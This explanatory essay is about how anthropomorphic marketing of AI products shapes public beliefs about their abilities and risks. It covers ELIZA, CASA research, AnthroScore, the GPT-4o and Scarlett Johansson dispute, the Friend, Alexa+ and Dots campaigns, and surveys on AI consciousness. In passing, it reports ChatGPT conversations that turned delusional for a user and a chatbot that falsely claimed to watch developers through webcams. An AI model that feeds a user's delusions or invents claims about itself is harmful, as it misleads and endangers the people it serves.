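# How human-like marketing of AI products shapes what the public believes about their abilities and risks

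## What human-like AI marketing is and what it may change

Replika is a chatbot app that its maker, Luka, has advertised as "the AI companion who cares". In that slogan, Luka gives software a social role and a feeling, and refers to it as "who", a word normally used for people. Human-like marketing, usually called "anthropomorphic marketing" in the research literature, consists of advertising, launch events, product names and executives' statements that present an AI product as having human traits. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, and customers do this with or without a company's encouragement. The marketing matters because what people believe about a chatbot affects what they ask it, whether they check its answers and how much private information they give it.

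Human-like marketing takes several forms, and one campaign often combines them. Companion framing, the form in Luka's slogan, presents an AI system as a friend, partner or social presence instead of a tool or machine. A voice persona is a designed speaking voice with a consistent character, name and manner, as in the familiar case of Amazon's Alexa. *Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Uysal, Alavi and Bezençon of research published up to November 2021, cites Alexa as an example of marketers selling AI in human terms. Even without a voice, a human first name such as Claude can suggest a person in a way that a technical name like GPT-4 does not. Film references borrow a character the audience already knows. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its chief executive alluded to *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system that has a warm female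 voice.

Mental verbs such as "thinks", "understands" and "cares" are the least conspicuous form of human-like marketing. They slip into product descriptions because the alternatives are clumsy. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a post for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, recommends writing that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" instead of that it "changed its mind". It also points out that journalists constantly use such verbs, perhaps repeating developers' language without noticing, so advertising is rarely the only reason customers see AI as human-like.

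### Why people respond socially to machines

The earliest well-known case is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s and which many people now consider the first chatbot. As Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA*, the program scanned a typed sentence for keywords and gave priority to the highest-ranking one. It then looked for a template that fitted the sentence and put pieces of the sentence into a stock reply. One template matched any sentence with "you" somewhere before a final "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could keep the word between the two pronouns and print "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure did not depend on what "hate" means. If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. This routine is what users encountered, although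 Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), in *Inventing ELIZA*, argue from the recovered source code that ELIZA was a much more sophisticated platform than the routine suggests.

Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the client lead and turns statements back as questions. He observed that ELIZA performed best when users were first told to "talk" to it as they would to a psychiatrist. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat trip and answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he is ignorant of boats. Users likewise credited ELIZA with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, all of which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Like an advertisement, the opening instruction told people what sort of partner to expect.

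According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, Weizenbaum later recalled that when his secretary first tried ELIZA, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. In 1976 he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers now use the term ELIZA effect for the tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program has, often while knowing that it is a computer. The evidence from the ELIZA story, though, is limited to one man's observations and a recollection, with no comparison group.

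Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, at Stanford University, ran experiments with comparison groups in the 1990s. They took established findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiments again. In a 1994 study of politeness, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the computer's performance on that same machine gave it 5.6 on the study's index, while those who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. People are similarly kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks for their opinion than when someone else does. The computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I". Participants in this line of research, many of them experienced computer users, insisted they had not been polite to a machine.

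*Social and Natural Interfaces* (Nass and Reeves, 1997) concluded from such results that all people expect computers to obey a wide range of social rules, an idea known as "computers are social actors". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) described people as applying those rules "mindlessly", and a mindless reaction is not a belief. Somebody can thank a voice assistant out of habit and sincerely deny that it has feelings to hurt, so polite behaviour is poor evidence that a person attributes a mind to the machine.

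The classic finding has also failed to replicate. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness study with 132 participants, where the original had ten in each group, and both groups gave the computer 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new to them, and that desktop computers stopped being new long ago. There are other possible explanations. For instance, students in 2022 may have assumed that the two machines shared data over a network, and so been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the theory still holds for chatbots because they are new enough and rich enough in social cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes another possibility, that with practice people develop separate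 habits for dealing with machines and stop applying the ones they use with each other. Neither the Stanford results nor the failed replication can establish how people treat a talking companion app, which has most of the social cues that the desktop computer lacked.

Nass and Reeves explained automatic reactions, while the standard account of beliefs is the three-factor theory in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), which aims to explain why people anthropomorphize in some situations and not in others. The first factor, "elicited agent knowledge", is what people already know about humans and how readily a thing brings it to mind. Everyone has a lifetime's knowledge of people and hardly anyone knows language models as well, so people tend to draw on what they know about humans to understand a language model, especially if the product has eyes or a voice. The second, "effectance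 motivation", is the wish to understand and predict what something will do. When a product behaves in ways its owner cannot explain, the owner may attribute the behavior to moods and intentions. The third, "sociality motivation", is the wish for company, and the theory implies that lonely people will see more of a person in a machine than others do.

Marketers can use each factor. A first name and a warm voice bring human knowledge to mind, "it gets to know you" offers a way to make sense of an opaque system, and companion framing appeals directly to the wish for company. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) applies the theory to AI characters that older people meet in the role of family. The theory also implies that the same advertisement will affect some people more than others. *Who Sees Human?* presents a measure of how strongly individuals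 tend to anthropomorphize, which predicts how much they trust a non-human agent and how much responsibility they assign to it. An average across an audience can therefore hide a large effect on a few people, who may be the customers a companion product attracts.

### Message, design and exposure effects

If a customer comes to believe that a chatbot cares, the belief may have come from the advertising, from the chatbot's manner or from months of conversation. A message effect is a change in belief that comes from what people hear or read about a product. *Talking body* recounts that when Nass and his colleagues labelled computers "teammates", people viewed them more favourably than computers without the label. A design effect comes from how the product looks, sounds or talks during use. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) found that a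 minimal set of cues was enough to give a computer a personality, and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human personality. An exposure effect appears only after repeated use. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked with a chatbot over three weeks. They began with enthusiasm, but their ratings of its likability and their intimacy with it fell with each conversation.

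Evidence about one of these effects does not carry over to the others. People who read an advertisement and fill in a questionnaire have not used the product, so their answers cannot show whether an hour of clumsy replies would undo the advertisement's effect. Researchers who compare two voices normally give both groups the same description of the system, so they do not test the effect of changing that description, as an advertiser would. Either result might fade, grow or reverse by the sixth week of use. Surveys of existing customers cannot separate the effects, because those customers saw the slogan, heard the voice and kept using the app. A company can quickly rewrite a slogan, but this will not help much if the voice is the cause of customers' beliefs.

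In real use, the effects also influence each other. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, describe a loop in which a robot's appearance creates a first impression, the impression affects how people interpret the robot's behaviour, and the behaviour then confirms or corrects the impression. In their example, a robot backs away when a person approaches, and one observer concludes that it is frightened while another concludes that it is politely making room. An advertisement that had called the robot shy could plausibly influence which interpretation people choose. Most of the advertisement's effect would then appear during use, and a test of the advertisement alone would miss it.

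Phillips and de Visser also stress the difference between what a designer built and what people infer. Some human-like designs don't make anyone think of a human, and people readily attribute intentions to plain machines when no designer suggested them. The same caution applies to marketing. A campaign full of mental verbs shows what a company wanted its audience to think, but judging whether it worked requires evidence from the audience.

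### Four outcomes to judge

"Do people see it as human?" is too blunt a question to put to that audience. At least four separate things may change.

| Outcome | What it means | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution | How far a person believes the system can think, feel, intend or be conscious | Does it understand how you feel? |
| Capability belief | What a person expects the system to be able to do, and how reliably | Would it spot a mistake in your tax return? |
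| Attachment | An emotional bond with the system, with signs such as sadness when access ends | Would you miss it if the company shut it down? |
| Risk perception | A person's own judgment of how likely and how serious harm from the product is | How likely is its advice to hurt someone? |

These four can change independently. A user may find a companion app warm but not trust its information about medication, and a driver may rely on a navigation system without feeling any affection for it. Researchers distinguish affective trust, which is based on feelings of warmth and care, from cognitive trust, which is based on judgments of competence. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants* divides mind attribution into the capacity to think and the capacity to feel, and argues that people who want company pay more attention to the capacity to feel. Different cues also prompt different attributions.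 Phillips and de Visser cite evidence that a robot's face leads people to credit it with feelings and moral sense, while arms and hands lead them to credit it with physical abilities. Risk perception is the hardest of the four to predict from the others. Someone who thinks a system has intentions may feel safer because those intentions seem good, or less safe because they might be bad.

What people believe about an AI system can differ from how they act with it. Reliance means acting on or agreeing with a system's output, whether or not the output is right, and a person who is short of time can rely heavily on a system they rate as untrustworthy. A disclosure, meaning a statement that tells users they are dealing with an AI system or what its limits are, may likewise change one outcome but not another. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) points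 out that telling people "this is AI" may change how they interpret the face, the voice and the friendly manner, but does not remove them. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, could want privacy with ELIZA without thinking it was a person.

### The dispute over human-like presentation

Critics fear that people will take human-like presentation at face value. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that developers use human-like language to make their products look more capable than they are, and that users then weigh a chatbot's output as though it came from someone with empathy and a sense of responsibility. Maeda (2025), in *Misplaced Capabilities*, similarly attributes misplaced trust to the interaction between human-like features and users' own perceptions. Critics also object that this presentation blurs responsibility. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji describe a mother who asked ChatGPT to report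 what had gone wrong after her son's conversations with it turned delusional. It produced paragraphs of apparent remorse, though it could not examine its own failure, and the company that could have answered for the product was not part of the conversation. Their post is advocacy, and they report no test of whether wording by itself changes what people believe. Their view that the evidence did not support selling AI systems as "agents" is also dated, because agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether an expectation is inflated depends on what the product could do at the time.

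Defenders argue that conversational products are convenient because anyone who can hold a conversation can use one without a manual. Phillips and de Visser cite pooled evidence that anthropomorphism can bring benefits when people work with robots, though the benefits vary considerably with the task and the design. They add that people see human traits in things by default, and that designers may do better to plan for this habit than to fight it. The arguments from comfort and access are almost as old as ELIZA. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a computer psychotherapist for a few dollars a session. According to Smithsonian magazine, the AI pioneer John McCarthy answered Weizenbaum's objections by writing that such therapy "would be moral if it would cure people". Whether it would is an empirical question, and the research up to 2021 gave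 no general answer. Of the 69 empirical articles that Uysal and colleagues reviewed, 36 reported only benefits or only harms, and in the other 33 the result depended on the setting or on the user's age, gender or personality.

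## Recording what an AI launch tells its audience

Human-like presentation helps some users and harms others, so anyone assessing a campaign needs an exact record of what its audience saw and heard. Memory is not reliable enough, because a customer may remember that a product "seemed human" but not whether the impression came from a slogan, a laugh in the demo or a cartoon face on the sign-up screen. The company would need to make a different change in each case.

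### Building the record

The assessor first collects everything the company used to address customers: each version of each advert, the launch demo, the app-store description, executives' posts and the product's opening screens. Every item needs a date and a saved copy, because companies revise their pages. For example, OpenAI published the blog post *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* on May 19, 2024, and three days later added the dates on which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had approached the actress Scarlett Johansson. By then those dates were at the centre of a public dispute.

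News reports cannot replace the original advertisements, because they may quote the same line differently. In 2025, Friend, a start-up that sells a wearable AI pendant, put up posters across the New York subway. Fortune (2025) quotes one slogan as "I'll never bail on dinner plans", while WNYC's *Do You Need an AI 'Friend?'* has "our dinner plans". The difference matters because "our" presents dinner as something the pendant and its owner do together. A photograph of the poster would show which wording is correct.

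The assessor then records each human-like cue on its own line, whether it is a word, a name, a pronoun, a face or a tone of voice. The line should show who is meant to be speaking. Most advertising describes a product from outside, but Friend wrote its posters in the first person, as if the pendant were talking. The line should also show whether the cue belongs to the advertising or to the product, since a cue in the advertising could cause a message effect and a cue in the product could cause a design effect. Demos are hard to classify because viewers hear the real product but, until they can use it themselves, only in the moments the company chose to show.

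The record pairs each cue with what it implies, written as a plain statement that a customer could accept or reject. Most of these statements concern ability, feeling, relationship or safety, which roughly match capability belief, mind attribution, attachment and risk perception. Replika's slogan about a companion "who cares" implies "this app has feelings about me" and "this app is my companion", but nothing about ability. Researchers can later ask people who saw the campaign and people who did not whether they agree with the same statements.

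Stated limits need to be recorded the same way, along with exactly where they appear, because far more people may read a warning under the slogan than the same warning on a help page. It also helps to record limits separately from controls. If a company promises that its agent will ask before buying anything, customers learn that they can stop a purchase, but not how often the agent would pick the wrong item.

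A second person should code the material without seeing the first person's notes. If two careful coders read a line differently, customers probably do too, so the assessor should keep a record of the disagreement even after the coders resolve it.

### Scoring pronouns with AnthroScore

Coding by hand is slow, and a large company may publish hundreds of pages about one product. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) automatically measures how far a text frames a thing as human. It relies on the fact that English writers normally use "he" or "she" for people and "it" for objects. If someone removes a product's name from a sentence and "she" fits the gap better than "it", the rest of the sentence must describe the product somewhat like a person.

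A program finds every sentence that mentions the product and replaces the mention with a blank. A masked language model, which is a model trained to fill in missing words, then gives each possible word a probability. The program adds up the probabilities of the human pronouns to get H and those of the non-human pronouns to get N, and calculates a score for the sentence:

A = ln(H / N)

At a score of 0, the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely. At 1, a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a non-human one, and a negative score means a non-human pronoun such as "it" is more likely. If the human pronouns had a combined probability of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10, the sentence would score ln 3, or about 1.1. A text's score is the average of its sentence scores.

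To check the measure, two of the researchers judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores, marking whether each attributed emotion, human-like behaviour or thought to the technology. After two rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sentences they marked as anthropomorphic were more likely to score above the average. But the average in the random sample was −3.28, a score at which non-human pronouns are about 27 times as likely as human ones. A sentence can therefore count as relatively human-like even when non-human pronouns are much more likely. For this reason, AnthroScore is more useful for comparing similar texts, such as one company's product pages from two years, than for judging a single page.

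The measure also does not distinguish between claiming that a model has a human ability and denying it. Cheng and colleagues print "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes" as a high-scoring sentence. A safety team might have written it as a warning, but it scores high because thinking and making mistakes are things that people do. Another sentence, about AI models with "the capability to mimic" human cognition, scores low. An assessor also cannot apply a list of suspicious verbs from one kind of text to another. In computer science and statistics abstracts, "achieve" and "show" were typical of high-scoring sentences, but in computational linguistics abstracts they were typical of low-scoring ones.

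Adverts are harder to score than the research abstracts and news headlines that Cheng and colleagues used, where writers usually name a technology and describe it in full sentences. Friend's adverts use "I", so the program has no product name to remove. An analyst could change "I" to "the pendant", but the score would then depend partly on the rewriting. In a campaign with three slogans, one odd sentence can also swing the average. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) replaces the average with a yes-or-no test of whether a text has at least one sentence above zero. By that standard, 34% of research abstracts were anthropomorphic in January 2023 and 40% in December 2024. The result is easier to explain than an average logarithm, though a long product page has more chances of a "yes" than a short one.

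Cheng and colleagues found that news headlines scored higher than the abstracts of the research they covered, so an assessor who collects press coverage together with a company's own material may blame the company for a journalist's wording.

### Sorting expressions with the DeVrio taxonomy

In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) supply categories for the human traits that a sentence suggests, which AnthroScore's number does not identify. They gathered 395 outputs from chatbots and similar systems, including ELIZA, ChatGPT, Replika and Friend's pendant, each with the user message that prompted it. The outputs came from 50 published sources in which someone had described the system as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers annotated each output, marking anything a reader might take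 as human-like, and the team added cases until no new types appeared. They identified 19 types of expression, among them intelligence, emotions, relationships, intention, morality, vulnerability and embodiment.

A coder starts with five broad "lenses", or prompts for what to look for. These are suggestions of internal states such as wishes, a social position such as friendship, a material body, autonomy in making decisions, and skill in communicating. The coder then assigns every specific type that applies and notes the words that justify it. Friend's slogan "I'll never leave dirty dishes in the sink" gets four codes. It suggests a body (embodiment), a shared home (relationships) and a promise about the future (intention). It is also a joke, which DeVrio and colleagues place under deliberate language manipulation, meaning a style that suggests someone chose it.

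The categories help an assessor separate cues that sound equally human but carry different risks. In one of the collected exchanges, a chatbot proposed brunch and the user asked how an AI could do that. DeVrio and colleagues suggest that such obviously false claims may do less harm than claims that are plausible for a machine, such as one chatbot's story of watching developers through their webcams. The same reasoning applies to Friend. People don't expect a pendant to do the washing-up, but the posters also define a friend as "someone who listens, responds, and supports you", and Fortune reports that the pendant has an always-listening microphone. Of all the cues in the campaign, "listens" is the closest to a literal description of the hardware and the one with consequences for privacy.

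DeVrio and colleagues count even the disclaimer "I'm just a language model!" as potentially human-like. The wording makes clear that the system isn't human, but it also suggests that the system can reflect on what it is. A coder should therefore record such a line twice, once as a human-like cue and once as a stated limit.

The main weakness for this purpose is that DeVrio and colleagues studied what systems wrote about themselves, while most advertising is what companies write about systems. No type exactly fits Amazon's description of its assistant Alexa+, "she's actually helpful". DeVrio and colleagues mention an earlier scheme by Inie and others for descriptions of AI, with categories for thinking, agency, biological metaphors and communication, and a coder may need both schemes. The types also overlap by design, so two coders can reach different totals for the same slogan even when both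 are careful. All the cases are English text. Most importantly, DeVrio and colleagues did not measure how strongly each type affects a reader, which they propose as future work, so adding up codes will not show which campaign is more persuasive.

### The GPT-4o launch

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o shows why an assessor should keep evidence about a campaign separate from guesses about its purpose. On May 13, 2024, OpenAI staff demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation with hardly any delay. The voice laughed, teased the presenters and answered a compliment with a remark about blushing, and many journalists called it flirtatious. Sam Altman marked the launch with a one-word post on X, "her". The year before, he had named *Her* as his favourite science fiction film (Fortune, 2024). Listeners soon remarked that one of ChatGPT's voices, called Sky, sounded like Scarlett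 Johansson, who voices the operating system in the film.

In a statement published a week after the demo, Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, telling her that people would find her voice comforting, and that she had declined. She said he asked her agent two days before the demo whether she would reconsider, but OpenAI released the system before they could talk. According to Fortune (2024), she said OpenAI "reluctantly" agreed to take Sky down after her lawyers wrote to Altman to ask how the company had created the voice. OpenAI said it had paused Sky out of respect for her.

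OpenAI agrees that Altman approached Johansson twice, though it dates the second approach to May 10, three days before the demo. It denies that Sky imitates her. According to its timeline, the casting call went out on May 10, 2023, and drew more than 400 submissions within a week. The casting team shortlisted 14 actors and narrowed the list further, and OpenAI chose the final five, who recorded that June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on September 11, about becoming a sixth voice. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, supports much of this. The Sky actor's agent told the Post that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. In brief recordings from the actor's first voice test, her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

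An assessor can therefore record the two approaches, the post, the casting dates and the withdrawal as facts. The claim that OpenAI chose the actor for her likeness to Johansson is an inference. The dates are strong evidence against the simplest version of that claim, that the company hired a substitute after Johansson refused, but they don't rule out the possibility that somebody had the film in mind while choosing the five voices. An agent can report what OpenAI told her client but not what its staff privately preferred. It is also unclear whether Altman's post referred to Sky, to Johansson or to the general idea of talking to a computer.

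OpenAI's casting criteria are better evidence of its intent, but they have attracted less attention. OpenAI and its casting directors wrote them in early 2023, before casting began. The criteria included "an approachable voice that inspires trust" and one that was "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring, charismatic". Most companies would like a trustworthy-sounding voice, but OpenAI has published the reaction it hoped to produce, so readers don't have to infer it from a resemblance.

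The blog post is also useful for coding how a launch describes a product's limits. OpenAI writes that it discussed the technology's limitations and risks with the voice actors, but it does not list those limitations or risks for customers. It promises that GPT-4o "handles interruptions smoothly" and "adapts to tone". The new voice mode was not yet available, and OpenAI planned to give paying users early access in the following weeks. Anyone who opened ChatGPT on the day of the launch could hear Sky, but only through the older voice mode from September 2023. Any change in beliefs about the new mode in those first days would have been a message effect, because the public could not yet use it.

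### What a film reference conveys

A film reference is hard to code because a single word refers to a whole story, and viewers remember different parts of it. Someone who knows only the premise of *Her* may expect a warm, witty partner who understands everything, while someone who remembers the ending knows that the operating system also loves hundreds of other people and eventually leaves. The coder should list fluent conversation, feeling, romance and abandonment as separate implications and mark each as possible rather than stated.

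In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. *Her* fits the pairing of gratification, in which AI satisfies people's desires, with alienation, in which people stop needing one another. Altman's post left his audience to choose between the two. He was more selective in September 2026, when he introduced Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, he described them as "inspired by the cool versions" of what people had watched in films growing up, which invites the audience to think of the hopes without the fears.

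Experiments can show what audiences believe after a story, which a survey of stories cannot. In Martina Mara and Markus Appel's *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), people who read a science fiction story before meeting a human-like robot found it less eerie than people in the comparison groups did. But reading a whole story and then meeting a robot is very different from seeing one word online, and the survey and the experiment were both published years before Altman's post. To isolate the effect of "her", researchers would need to show two groups the same demo, add the post for only one group, and ask everyone the same questions about ability, feeling and risk. They would also need to know who had seen the film.

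### Coding three later campaigns

Friend's campaign was large for a small company. Its founder, Avi Schiffmann, told Fortune that he had spent $1 million on it, when the company had raised barely $7 million in venture capital. The money bought 11,000 adverts in the subway, covering whole stations in some places. The billboard company Outfront describes Friend on its website as "positioning itself as 'a new kind of companion'".

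Amazon advertised Alexa+ during the Super Bowl in February 2026. In the ad, the actor Chris Hemsworth comes home to find his wife, Elsa Pataky, chatting with Alexa+ and decides that it is plotting against him. He warns her that it will act friendly "and then try to kill us" (MediaPost, *Amazon Twists AI Phobia In Super Bowl Ad*). He imagines several ways to die, until Alexa+ says he seems tense and offers to book him a massage.

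OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026, as agents that keep working when the user is not chatting with them. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, treats them as a reply to Meta's rival agent, Muse. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), OpenAI writes that Dots "learn what matters to you" and "find ways to help before you ask".

| Campaign | Cue | Type of cue | What it implies | Limits or controls alongside |
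|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | "I'll never bail on dinner plans" | Relationships, intention | Relationship: it is more dependable than human friends | None in the slogan |
| Friend | "someone who listens, responds, and supports you" | Described as a person | Feeling and relationship: it is on my side | None in the definition |
| Alexa+ | Hemsworth imagines his death, then gets the offer of a massage | Humour, agreeableness | Safety: fear of AI is silly. Ability: it can arrange services | None in the quoted dialogue |
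| Alexa+ | "she's actually helpful" | Human pronoun | Ability, with the standing of a person | None about errors |
| Dots | "learn what matters to you" | Intelligence, change over time | Ability: it adapts to me | User approves a refund request, in an example on the same page |
| Dots | "always has your back" | Relationships | Relationship and safety: it is loyal | None in the sentence |
| Dots | Colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name | Image and name | Relationship and safety: it is harmless, like a toy | None in the image |

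Amazon is the only one of the three companies to make danger the subject of its advert, but the danger it chose is outlandish. In the extended cut, Alexa+ closes the pool cover while Hemsworth is still in the water. Viewers can find this funny without learning about ordinary problems, such as an order for the wrong groceries. Amazon's accompanying article lists about a dozen uses for Alexa+, including ordering from a shop and linking a doorbell camera, but doesn't warn of any errors.

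OpenAI says more about safety, mostly by describing controls. After the passages about what Dots can do, the launch page has a section on keeping the user in charge, with headings on built-in protections, access permissions and the approval of actions. In the Japanese version, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), another heading presents Dots as the user's "bunshin", or other self, so an assessor should code each language version separately.

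According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, OpenAI announced Dots less than a day after delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. Dots run on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The delay belongs in the record as something the audience may have heard about that week, not as a stated limit of the product.

### Common coding mistakes

Counting all human-like words equally hides whether the claims they make can be checked. "Dots learn what matters to you" and "Replika loves you" would each add one to a tally of mental verbs. But "learn" has an established technical meaning, and anyone can check whether a Dot adjusts to a user's preferences after a few weeks, while no comparable check exists for love. DeVrio and colleagues put "I'm always learning and improving", a line from Microsoft's Bing Chat, under anticipation, recall and change, and another of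 its lines, "I love you", under relationships. AnthroScore does not make this distinction. "Learn" was one of the verbs most typical of its high-scoring sentences, largely because machine learning researchers use the word so often. A campaign for a scheduling tool that adapts to its users could therefore score as more human-like than a campaign for an artificial girlfriend.

Both tools also analyze only words. A transcript of the GPT-4o demo would lose the laughter and the warmth that OpenAI had asked its casting directors to find. Neither tool would capture the Dots characters at all, and even a coder who could see them would find them hard to classify. OpenAI describes them as "colorful fuzzy dot characters", which makes them closer to stuffed toys than to people, so a coder who looks only for human features would record nothing. The characters may still suggest something alive, friendly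 and unable to do much damage, which is an odd impression to give of software that, as Keverenge reports, can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

The most serious mistake is to treat a cue as proof of its effect on the audience. MediaPost suggested that an Amazon advert had made the fear of AI so absurd that the real technology would feel harmless by comparison, then added "Well, maybe." Tim Calkins, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, told Fortune (2026) that the same advert "might reinforce some people's very real concerns about AI". Both predictions are reasonable, and we can't tell which is right from the advert's content alone.

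Reactions to Friend's posters were easier to see, because riders wrote on them. One person added "Stop profiting off loneliness". A photograph in The Star's *A debate about AI plays out on New York City's subway walls* (2025) shows another poster with the words "We don't have to accept this future". Outfront counts the resulting conversation as a success and credits the campaign with "fueling awareness globally". That may well be right, but people can be aware of a product and despise it. The graffiti show that some riders understood the companion framing and rejected it. Those who wrote on the posters are not a random sample of riders, though, so an assessor cannot infer from the graffiti what other passengers came to believe.

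## Finding out what the public already believes about AI

An assessor who measures beliefs only after a campaign cannot tell which of them the campaign produced. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), a study for the Sentience Institute, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis report that 17% of American adults in late 2024 believed that some existing AI was sentient, meaning that it could feel things such as pleasure and pain. If a pollster had found the same percentage among subway riders a week after Friend's posters went up in 2025, it would have been easy to blame the campaign, even though the belief was already that common nationally.

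A baseline measures what the intended audience believed before it saw the campaign. The best baseline uses the plain statements from the coding record, such as "this app has feelings about me". The assessor asks similar people about these statements before and after the campaign, in the same words and order. If the campaign is already running, the assessor can question people who haven't seen it, though New York commuters may differ from people elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the campaign. Published national surveys are free, but they cover AI in general rather than one company's pendant.

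### Four ways to ask

The quickest way to find out what people believe is to ask them directly whether a system is conscious. The answers are hard to interpret because people mean different things by "conscious". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) also points out that a person can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it. The answer options matter too. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 17% said that sentient AI existed, 45% said it did not, and 38% were not sure. Excluding the unsure respondents would raise the share who said it existed to 27%.

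A list of mental capacities replaces the single word with several narrower questions. For example, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) includes three items about how far chatbots have minds of their own, intentions and emotions, which an assessor could ask customers to rate from 0 to 10. Separate items are useful because beliefs about feeling and thinking can have different consequences. *The Embodied Hijack* describes an experiment in which attributing mental states to a language model predicted trust in its advice differently than attributing intelligence to it did. However, a list also presents people with ideas they may never have considered. Someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot has plans may circle 2 out of 10 to be cautious.

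Asking for a metaphor avoids this, because people choose their own words. But metaphors can be ambiguous. Someone who writes that AI is like a friend may believe it cares about them, or only that it is useful.

The last method is to show people a specific task and ask how often the product would get it right in 100 tries. This is the only one of the four methods whose answers an assessor can check, by giving the product the task 100 times. It measures only beliefs about capability, so it would miss a customer who thinks the product is bad at arithmetic but believes it loves them. The results also go out of date whenever the company changes the model.

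### What people say about AI minds

The best-known survey on this subject is Colombatto and Fleming's, published in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a majority of a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and more frequent users attributed more. That majority would include anyone who thought ChatGPT even very slightly conscious. Retellings soon dropped the qualification "some degree". *Who believes that artificial intelligence can be conscious?* (Giebel, 2025) cites a Forbes article reporting that two-thirds of Americans think systems such as ChatGPT are conscious.

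In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked the public and AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems had subjective experience, which they defined in part as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". The median answer was 5% from the public and 1% from AI researchers. The public's mean was 16%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. That minority is probably more relevant to a company selling AI companions than the median respondent is.

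The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that surveys people around the world about AI, published a much higher figure. In *How the World Lives with AI*, its summary of a year of surveys, 36.3% of people had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". Feeling understood by an AI is very different from feeling that it seems conscious, yet the summary also says that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, lists what respondents said had given them the feeling. One answer, which 34 participants endorsed, was "She understood exactly what I meant and gave me great suggestions". That respondent described good advice and called the AI "she", but didn't clearly say anything about consciousness.

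| Survey | Who and when | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | Representative US sample, published 2024 | How far ChatGPT has conscious experience | A majority said to some degree |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 825 US adults, May 2024 | The chance that AI has subjective experience now | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Ipsos sample | 1,099 US adults, November–December 2024 | Whether sentient AI exists | 17% yes, 38% not sure |
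| Pauketat and colleagues, Prolific sample | 1,510 US adults, November–December 2024 | Whether sentient AI exists | 11% yes, 25% not sure |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Over 6,000 people in 70 countries, 2025 index | Whether an AI had ever seemed to understand their emotions or seemed conscious | 36.3% yes |

These results are compatible. A person could give a 5% chance that AI has experiences, answer "no" when asked whether sentient AI exists, and remember a chatbot that seemed to understand them perfectly. That person would count as a believer in some rows of the table and a sceptic in others. The three American surveys are also at least two years old, and people have since been able to talk to far more capable systems.

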